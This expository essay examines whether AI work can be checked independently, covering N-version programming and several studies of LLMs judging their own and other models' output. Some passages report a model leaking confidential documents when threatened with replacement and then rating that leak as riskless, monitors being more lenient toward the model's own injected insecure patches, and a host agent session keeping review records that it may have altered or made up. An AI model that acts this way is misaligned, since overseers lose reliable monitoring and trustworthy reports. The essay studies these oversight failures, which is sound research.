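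The comparison also does not measure errors directly. Either a positive or a negative result can be wrong, and Scheel and colleagues had no independent record of which results in the 223 papers were correct. They measured how much the published results seem to depend on someone having seen them before deciding whether to publish.

Timing is the most likely reason for whatever part of the gap comes from the format itself. The journal still uses scientists as reviewers, and they can share the authors' assumptions, but neither side can adapt its decision to the outcome. The authors commit to a plan and the journal commits to publishing, and comparing finished papers can't show how much each commitment contributes. A research team that locks an agent's plan but releases only its positive findings has copied just the first commitment.

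It is also harder to guarantee that a language model wrote its plan before seeing the results. In a typical psychology experiment, researchers can't look at the results when they write the plan because they haven't collected the data yet. An AI agent often starts with a complete dataset and can run an analysis in seconds, so the date on its plan proves little unless someone controlled its access to the data. Opening a new conversation doesn't fully solve this. If a paper about the dataset was in the model's training data, the model may have learned the result, in which case every copy with the same weights has learned it too.

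### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In multi-version, or *N-version*, programming, separate programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions all run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If there are three versions and they fail independently, two will rarely fail together, so the system can be much more reliable than any single version.

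*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

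The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson first took each version's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, from the million runs. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The researchers calculated P₁, the chance that exactly one version fails, in the same way. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates implied that two or more versions would fail on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so the researchers rejected the assumption of independence.

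If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one input. They did so on 704 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

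Voting still helped considerably. Single versions failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three failed on about 40 per million, according to figures Knight and Leveson later gave in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about one per million. A designer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra versions but would have expected a system more than thirty times as reliable as the real one.

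The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the technique, and his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate. In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that no one had data showing that better testing removes shared faults in particular. This seems right, since a tester may overlook the same case that the programmers did.

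The critics also claimed a different result from a later UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) then analyzed the faults in the 27 programs.

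Knight and Leveson answered the complaint that their problem was too small to allow much diversity by saying that both their experiment and the UCLA one were small by industry standards. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it dictated algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A designer who gives several agents the same detailed plan may also leave them less room to differ, and would then be wrong to count their agreement as independent support for the plan.

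Knight and Leveson's failure counts may overstate how many errors would get past an approval step that requires agreement. A former student of Avizienis argued that a system should count as having failed only if a majority of its versions produce the *same* wrong answer. Knight and Leveson rejected this because the system is supposed to keep working, and one that can't find a majority has stopped. The student's objection matters more for approval than for missile defence, because an approval step can often be allowed to stop. If two versions of an analysis give different wrong answers, the disagreement can block the paper, which delays it but releases no error. Some of the engineering systems that Knight and Leveson describe work this way. In a Swedish railway system, for example, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

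The best answer to the critics was a replication led by David Eckhardt of NASA, whose group included one of the critics and tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson report that this work, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The wider dispute continued, and in 2005 another of the critics still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and did not conclude that multi-version programming is useless.

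The experiment used different authors but gave them all the same specification, so they did not differ in what they had been told, as an independent nurse and a primed one do. Using different authors made the voting system more reliable, but the difficulty of the problem still caused shared failures, even among people on opposite sides of the country. Every shared fault the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers were not the main explanation.

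Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with them again. The 1986 figures don't apply to programs that all come from one model, because those programs lack the students' variety of education and work experience. Random variation in a model's responses can make the programs look different without removing a misconception the model has learned. If it has learned that comparing cosines is the same as comparing angles, most of the versions could contain that mistake and would then outvote any correct version.

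## Experiments on models that judge their own work

Unlike with nurses, the same language model can both produce work and check it, and an experimenter can move the work out of the conversation where the model produced it without changing a word. Several researchers have done this to measure how far a model's judgement of its own work depends on where the work appears, and how much of the problem with self-checking remains after the move.

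### The same action in three places

A language model's input marks which parts the user wrote and which parts the model wrote, so a model can treat work as its own without being told that it is. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's judgement by asking for ratings in three formats.

In the same-turn format, the model produces an action and rates it in one response. In the later-turn format, the action appears as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context format, a user presents the action in a new conversation, usually without naming its author. Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias as the gap between a model's ratings of actions in its own turns and its ratings of actions in a fresh context.

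The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (though the paper's list has eleven names), including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. For one set of coding tasks, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, and chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a *patch*, a proposed code change, and rated its correctness. The software's own tests decided whether the patch worked, so the result didn't depend on any model's opinion.

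For another set, the researchers planted comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, with instructions to do something insecure. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, then asked how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared scenarios, half of them with phishing or scam emails. They also included a simulated company mailbox from which a model threatened with replacement could leak confidential documents.

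For correctness, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. Suppose two working patches get ratings of 8 and 9, and two faulty ones get 3 and 5. The working patch has the higher rating in all four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge raises the 5 to 8.5, that faulty patch is rated above one of the working patches and the AUROC falls to 0.75. If the judge instead raises all four ratings by a point, the AUROC stays at 1.

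The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.89 in the turn that produced the patch. In that same turn, the judge misranked about 11 in 100 pairs of working and faulty patches, compared with 1 in 100 in a fresh context, because ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones. A designer can correct for a judge that rates every patch too highly by raising the pass mark, but this doesn't correct the ranking. These figures come from one setting, and the paper's text and figure caption name different models as the judge.

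The AUROC fell only when the judge had written the patch itself. When a judge rated another model's patches, presented in the same formats as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks actions for danger or error, on a fixed set of examples. Here that test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 for a monitor that scores 0.89 in use.

In one of the settings with planted comments, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Every patch in that set was insecure, so each approval was a false acceptance, and the experiment can't show whether the models also became more likely to approve safe patches.

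Some individual ratings moved much further. In the mailbox simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, though five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models the researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

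The bias did not appear everywhere. When the researchers presented prepared essays on ethical questions as the models' own, seven of the ten models judged them more harmful on average. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias.

A reader of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the summary posted on the forum LessWrong, wondered how much of the effect comes from the work appearing twice in the context and how much from the process that led up to it. Other models' patches appeared in the same format and did much less harm to the ratings, which is evidence against repetition as the main cause. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short, simple tasks. Their experiments don't show what happens in long agent sessions, where the conversation holds far more of the agent's earlier reasoning.

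### Telling a model who wrote the work

In these experiments, merely telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its risk rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the patches came from the judging model, said that they came from another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

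*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear effect of labels. The study tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-written sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Each model then judged pairs of selections that it had earlier scored about equally, one its own and one another model's. The prompt labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised average ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion, and the effect was in the same direction for all ten judges. The true source made no significant difference.

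These two results are closer when expressed as a share of each scale. Chae and colleagues found a shift of about 5% to 10% of the range on a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, while half a point out of ten is 5%. Selecting story ingredients also has no right answer, so a label can matter more there than in judging a security flaw.

A label can also make a model more likely to change its first answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven models changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt presented a counterargument as their own earlier reasoning. The models seem to give extra weight to whatever the prompt credits to them, whether or not it supports what they said before. Leaving the author's name out of a review request is a simple way to avoid this.

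### The self-correction blind spot

Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict, but a model can also notice a mistake unprompted while it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own response, then letting the model continue. In one example, a model corrected a user who gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but when its own response began with that answer, it stopped there without correcting it.

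Tsui measures the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, but 21% of the time when it is in its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The errors ranged from slips in simple sums to flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions.

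The models often had the knowledge to correct these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to ordinary fine-tuning datasets, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models, whose training contains many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably help, but the difference in tasks may explain this. A model could be good at catching a mistake in the middle of a calculation and still be lenient towards a patch it has finished and handed over.

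The 64.5% figure is relative to the models' accuracy when a user made the same error, and Tsui planted most of the errors, so it isn't the share of their own mistakes that models miss. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and may have missed many of the others because they lacked it. The result suggests that models often still can't catch a real mistake when it is moved out of their own turn.

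### Wrong answers in a fresh context

Jin and colleagues had six small open models answer questions about medical images, such as where in the body a finding lies. Each model then judged all six models' wrong answers, including its own, always in a fresh context and without being told which model had written the answer. The models made 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers.

The odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53 in the earlier calculation of released errors come from this test. All six models favoured their own wrong answers, even after the analysis allowed for judges that accept almost anything and models that make more believable mistakes.

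Part of this is a general preference for their own answers. Jin and colleagues ran a control with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average across the six models, the judges accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and about 18 points when they were wrong. The difference between these two figures was 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). No single model showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for testing six models, so the claim that the preference is stronger for wrong answers depends on the average.

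A model that mistakes a shadow for a fracture when answering a question may well repeat the mistake when it checks the answer in a fresh context. Jin and colleagues tested this by hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt corrected 8.3%. In 75.7%, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the other 16.0% it made a different error or gave an unclear answer. The researchers also tested an approval rule that accepted an answer if the second attempt agreed with it. On all five datasets, this rule accepted more wrong answers than asking the model for a verdict did.

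Khullar and colleagues found little of this preference in a fresh context. In the LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, they say that without cues to authorship, the models rated their own code about as strictly as other models' code. One possible reason is that they averaged over working and faulty patches, while Jin and colleagues examined wrong answers separately. The models and tasks also differed, and larger models may be less likely to repeat a misreading of code than small models are to repeat a misreading of a medical image. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

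The medical study also tested a way to get a better check from the same model, using three fresh contexts. In the first, the model identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the accepted answer from a rival. In the second, it looks for that feature without seeing either answer. In the third, it matches what it found to one of the two answers without knowing which had been accepted. The method divides information among the three contexts and replaces a broad question ("is this right?") with a narrow one about a single feature.

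On average, this method accepted about 40% of wrong answers, compared with about 73% for an ordinary fresh-context check. Going by the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report, it also rejected about 38% of right answers, compared with 16% for the ordinary check. The six models initially got about 59% of the questions wrong. Under the formula for released errors, at these average rates, about 55% of the answers that passed the ordinary check would still be wrong, compared with about 48% of those that passed the narrower one. The ordinary check therefore did very little, while the narrower one reduced errors more but also rejected many more right answers.

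### Cross-Context Review

Judging one answer is easier than finding unknown faults in a long document. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the harder task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions.

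*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who complains about every line has perfect recall but terrible precision. The F1 score combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high. The table shows averages over documents, so each F1 score differs slightly from what the formula gives for the averages beside it.

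| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | Full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Original request and document | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Full conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

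All four did badly, each missing more than 70% of the planted errors. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the scoring program counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it was a real mistake.

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat every alternative and kept its lead in all three runs, but the statistical tests used only the first run. Song corrected this in the revised version. The fresh session scored 37.2% in the first run but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the others, and it ranked first in only one run. With scores averaged over the runs, it still beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, corrected for multiple comparisons). It did not significantly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a fresh session that included the original request (p = 0.057).

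The surviving result supports only the advice to open a new session for a second review. Even in that comparison, the reviewers also differed in language. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the scoring program compared their words with a Korean answer key. Song notes that this could have lowered the fresh sessions' scores, but the model may also reason better in English, so it is unclear which group the difference favored.

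Finding no advantage over a single same-session review doesn't show that the two are equally good, because thirty documents are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Planted errors may also make same-session review look better than it is, since Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient when judging work they actually produced.

Song also had the draft of the paper reviewed in fresh sessions. One session found that 7 of 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. The first version still credited Tsui with figures for the blind spot that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song discovered this by comparing the citations with their sources, which changes the information available as well as the context.

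### When the host session keeps the records

The revision also showed that the experiment itself failed to separate duties. Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, a programming agent. A host session started the reviewing sessions, collected their findings and wrote them into result files. Nobody kept the reviewers' original output.

For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a follow-up with reviewers from other developers, Song reused the records and audited them. In several runs, all 30 result files had the same timestamp. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

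The host session may have pasted genuine findings into a script and used it to save them. It may also have shortened the findings, reworded them or made them up. The files would look the same in every case, so nobody can tell which happened without the original output. Song excluded the run and describes the other records as unverified.

This one run determined the paper's main conclusion. Its F1 score was 19.4%, well below the 25.7% and 28.6% of the other two same-session runs. The fresh session significantly beats all three alternatives if the run is included, but only repeated same-session review if it is excluded. Song's decision went against the paper's original claim, which makes the correction more credible, but that claim had depended on 30 records of unknown origin.

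Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, planted the errors, reviewed the documents and recorded the reviews. Fresh sessions separated the reviewers from the conversation that produced the documents, but the agent running the experiment also kept the record of the reviews. NIST advises that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit, and the same principle applies here. An ordinary program can save each response before any other model handles it. In the follow-up, the records of reviews by other developers' models included the original output, the name of the requested model, a duration and an individual timestamp, so Song could check them and identify 14 failed calls.

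### Ratings, detection and replication

These experiments measure different abilities, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. A rating can shift without changing the decision, as long as the work stays on the same side of the pass mark. A reviewer can also have no bias towards its own work and still fail to find a fault in it.

| Effect | What the researchers measured | Whose mistakes | Effect of a fresh context |
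|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias (Khullar and colleagues) | Ratings and approvals | Mostly the judge's own | Removes most of it |
| Stated authorship (Chae and colleagues) | Ratings | None, as there was no right answer | Does not remove it if the label remains |
| Self-correction blind spot (Tsui) | Correction while answering | Mostly planted | Not tested, but a user's message removes it by definition |
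| Own-error acceptance (Jin and colleagues) | Accept or refuse | The judge's own | Remains |
| Cross-Context Review (Song) | Detection of faults | Planted | Better than a second same-session review, but not clearly better than one |

None of these researchers repeated another's experiment with the same materials. The best-supported finding is that a model treats identical text differently depending on whether it appears in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues found this in models' ratings and Tsui found it in models' corrections, using largely different models and tasks.

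Among these experiments, only the one by Jin and colleagues shows a model accepting its own errors. In Chae and colleagues' blind ratings, most judges gave their own selections of story ingredients higher scores on average, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This fits the idea that a model repeats its own misreadings, since choosing story ingredients involves no fact to misread. It doesn't prove the idea, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

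Song's comparison of a fresh session with a single same-session review did not hold up within the same experiment, so it can't support a general claim that fresh sessions detect more errors. Moving approval out of the turn that produced the work is still worthwhile, because it adds little overhead and removes a leniency that can multiply false acceptances. But the same model in a new conversation will probably still miss many of the mistakes it made the first time.

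## Experiments with a second model or several roles

When a model repeats its mistakes in a new conversation, a designer can have a different model do the check or divide the job among several models. Either arrangement helps only if the models make different mistakes. Both also use more computation than a single call, so a fair test compares them with a single model using the same amount, such as by answering several times and taking a vote.

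### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

Raw agreement would overstate how alike the models are, since two models that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80% of them. The researchers therefore counted how often the models' answers matched on questions that both got wrong. HELM questions have three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random choices would match 12.7% of the time.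 The average pair matched 42.3% of the time.

The false acceptance rate depends on this 60% and on how often the approver is wrong when the producer is wrong. Suppose an approver answers each HELM question itself and accepts the producer's answer only if the two match. It therefore rejects a wrong answer even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two differ. If the approver is wrong on half of the questions that the producer gets wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match, it accepts 30% of the producer's wrong answers. If the two models chose at random among the wrong options, it would accept about 17%.

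Kim, Garg and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models most often gave the same wrong answer when both failed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, models from the same developer matched only 2.2 points more often, and accuracy mattered much more. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts the same wrong answer in about 74% of shared failures.

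Models from one developer often share training data or descend from the same base model. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to extend the other to images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Models with different brand names may also be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

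The regression doesn't explain why accurate models match more. One possible reason is that a good model's few remaining failures are mostly on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, where other good models fail in the same way.

This affects models used as judges. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

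Later experiments found similar clustering of errors among judges. Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Two of their judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. Using different models reduced the correlation but left much of it. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

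In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, a majority vote of 32 judges beat the best single judge on only one of three datasets and required 32 times as many calls. On one dataset, all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items. The paper notes that differences in item difficulty could be enough to cause this.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasts, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. By the formula for effective sample size, the three forecasts count as about 1.2 independent forecasts. Any competent forecasters would show some of this correlation, because they all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The paper's comparison figure for people (0.1 to 0.3) comes from earlier research, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

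### A second reviewer from another developer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tested whether a second model finds faults in a document that the first one missed, which multiple-choice questions and forecasts don't show. The test used the 30 documents and 150 planted errors from the Cross-Context Review experiment. It had ten conditions, each with three reviews of every document, for a total of 900 sessions. Four conditions reused the earlier reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the documents. These conditions therefore have the same problem of unverified records. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the documents with and without the original request.

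A single review by another model had no clear advantage. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Song then combined reviews in pairs and counted the planted errors that at least one reviewer found. Two fresh Claude sessions found 64 of the 150 (42.7%), while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

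Replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review changes the developer and may also bring in a better reviewer. In this comparison, one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. A better control is therefore a pair of GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 documents with complete records, that pair found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3 points). An experimenter could separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model by having each model write documents and review both its own and the others'. If GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude even in documents GPT-5.4 had written, ability would be the better explanation.

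The difference between the models may also have mattered. Two Claude sessions shared about 52% of their findings on average, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared about 46%. But the two models still tended to miss the same errors. The mixed pair found 85 errors between them, and would have found about 96 if each reviewer had found errors independently of the other.

A different training history doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, found only 20% to 24% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for a fresh Claude session, and its F1 score was no better than Claude's when Claude reviewed its own work in the same session. Flash's findings overlapped least with Claude's, at 36.5%, but low overlap alone doesn't show useful independence, because a reviewer that finds few errors will overlap little with any other.

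A second model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other developers' models were of this kind. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool mentioned in the document as nonexistent. An approver that acted on such alarms would wrongly reject some work, most likely documents about recent products.

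The best reviewer also varied with the material. Claude had the highest F1 score on code, but on technical tutorials all six conditions that used another developer's model scored higher than all four Claude conditions. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

The pairs used equal numbers of calls but not necessarily equal computation. Song recorded counts of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, only for the Gemini models, so GPT-5.4 may have used much more hidden reasoning per review. GPT-5.4 also ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder. Nobody recorded which folder it used, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files.

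The 56.7% is the top of the range across all runs, in which mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song also ran the comparison on 900 responses from an existing benchmark, with older models. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two reviews by the same model, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The evidence that mixed pairs find more errors therefore comes from only one set of documents.

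### A tribunal for factual claims

A designer can give models different jobs and let ordinary code make the final decision, instead of adding another reviewer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested such a system, the Tribunal, against alternatives that cost less or the same.

The study used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims checked by professional fact-checkers. Each claim came with a packet of evidence, usually eight passages. Some passages were the annotated questions and answers about that claim, and the rest came from other claims. Every arrangement used the same packet and could not search for more, so no role could contribute new information. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

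A Tribunal hearing works as follows:

1. Two proposers, an Advocate and a Challenger, read the claim and the evidence without seeing each other's replies. Each puts forward findings, which consist of quotations and a statement of whether they support or refute the claim.
2. Code checks that every quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the claim, the evidence and the quotations. It isn't told who proposed a quotation or what the quotation is supposed to show, and it states for itself what the quotation establishes.
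4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no fixed rule blocks the inference.
5. Code derives the verdict. If the admitted findings all support the claim, the verdict is "supported", and if they all contradict it, "refuted". If there are unresolved findings on both sides, the verdict is "conflicting evidence". If there are no admitted findings, the Tribunal abstains.

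The auditor is an approver, because no finding counts without its agreement. It isn't told what the quotation is meant to show, so it checks independently, which the Sydney nurses almost never did. The researchers call a decided verdict with its quotations a *certificate*. They tested it both on its own and as a replacement for a single judge's verdict, which stood whenever the Tribunal abstained.

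These are the results with one small model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, in every role:

| Arrangement | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Majority vote of five judgements | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge, with certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | About 21,000 | 157 |

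The last arrangement, with its separate roles, gave nine more correct verdicts than the single judge, a modest gain. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a vote gave ten more and used slightly fewer tokens than the separate roles. The difference between the two methods is well within chance (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 3.3 percentage points). The vote and the single judge differed in correctness on 8% of claims, even though the vote only repeated the judge's task, and both gains are small by comparison.

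Certificates also overturned six to eight correct verdicts in each of the six versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect, but a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. In one test, the researchers withheld the evidence about the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposers quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, the auditor judged that it undermined the claim, and the code issued a certificate that the claim was refuted.

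### Why the Tribunal abstained

The six versions of the Tribunal got between 153 and 164 verdicts right on their own, fewer than the small single judge, mainly because they abstained on almost half of the claims. The version in the table issued 166 certificates, abstained 132 times and failed to finish twice. The single judge was right on 63 of the claims this version abstained on. Abstentions counted as "not enough information", which was the correct verdict for some claims. No version got any of the 45 "conflicting evidence" claims right. Only two of the study's 958 certificates had that verdict, which requires admitted findings on both sides.

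Most abstentions resulted from how the code admits findings. The proposers submitted 388 findings, and the code admitted 208. Of the other 180, the auditor classified the quotation as neither supporting nor refuting the claim in 129 cases, and its classification was the opposite of the proposer's in 27. In the remaining 24, the two classifications matched, but a fixed rule blocked the finding.

One such rule caused an abstention on the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence contained three figures for tourism's share, none above 10.9%. In one version of the Tribunal, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the code required any time period used in a numerical comparison to appear in the claim, and the claim gave none. All six versions abstained, although three of the four models reached the right verdict as single judges.

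Counting only correct verdicts somewhat undervalues a check meant to stop wrong ones. If "not enough information" and abstention both mean that nothing is released, the single judge released 153 correct verdicts and 50 wrong ones, while the Tribunal released 130 correct and 36 wrong. The Tribunal therefore released 23 fewer correct verdicts and 14 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong verdict is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

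The Tribunal compares less favourably with the vote of five, at equal cost, than with the single judge. The vote released 163 correct verdicts and 49 wrong ones, while the Tribunal released 33 fewer correct verdicts and 13 fewer wrong ones. The Tribunal is therefore the better choice only if a wrong verdict does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A designer who compared it only with the single judge would adopt it too readily.

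### Another family with the same mistakes

Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the other parties. To test this, they replaced the auditor in a Tribunal that used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in every role with Google's Gemma 4 31B. Among certificates issued on claims that the larger Qwen model had got wrong as a single judge, 32 of 59 were wrong with the Gemma auditor, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that an auditor from another family makes more independent errors.

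The researchers measured shared errors with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two parties agree on a claim if both are right or both are wrong, even if their verdicts differ. Expected agreement is the agreement their accuracy would produce if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same claims.

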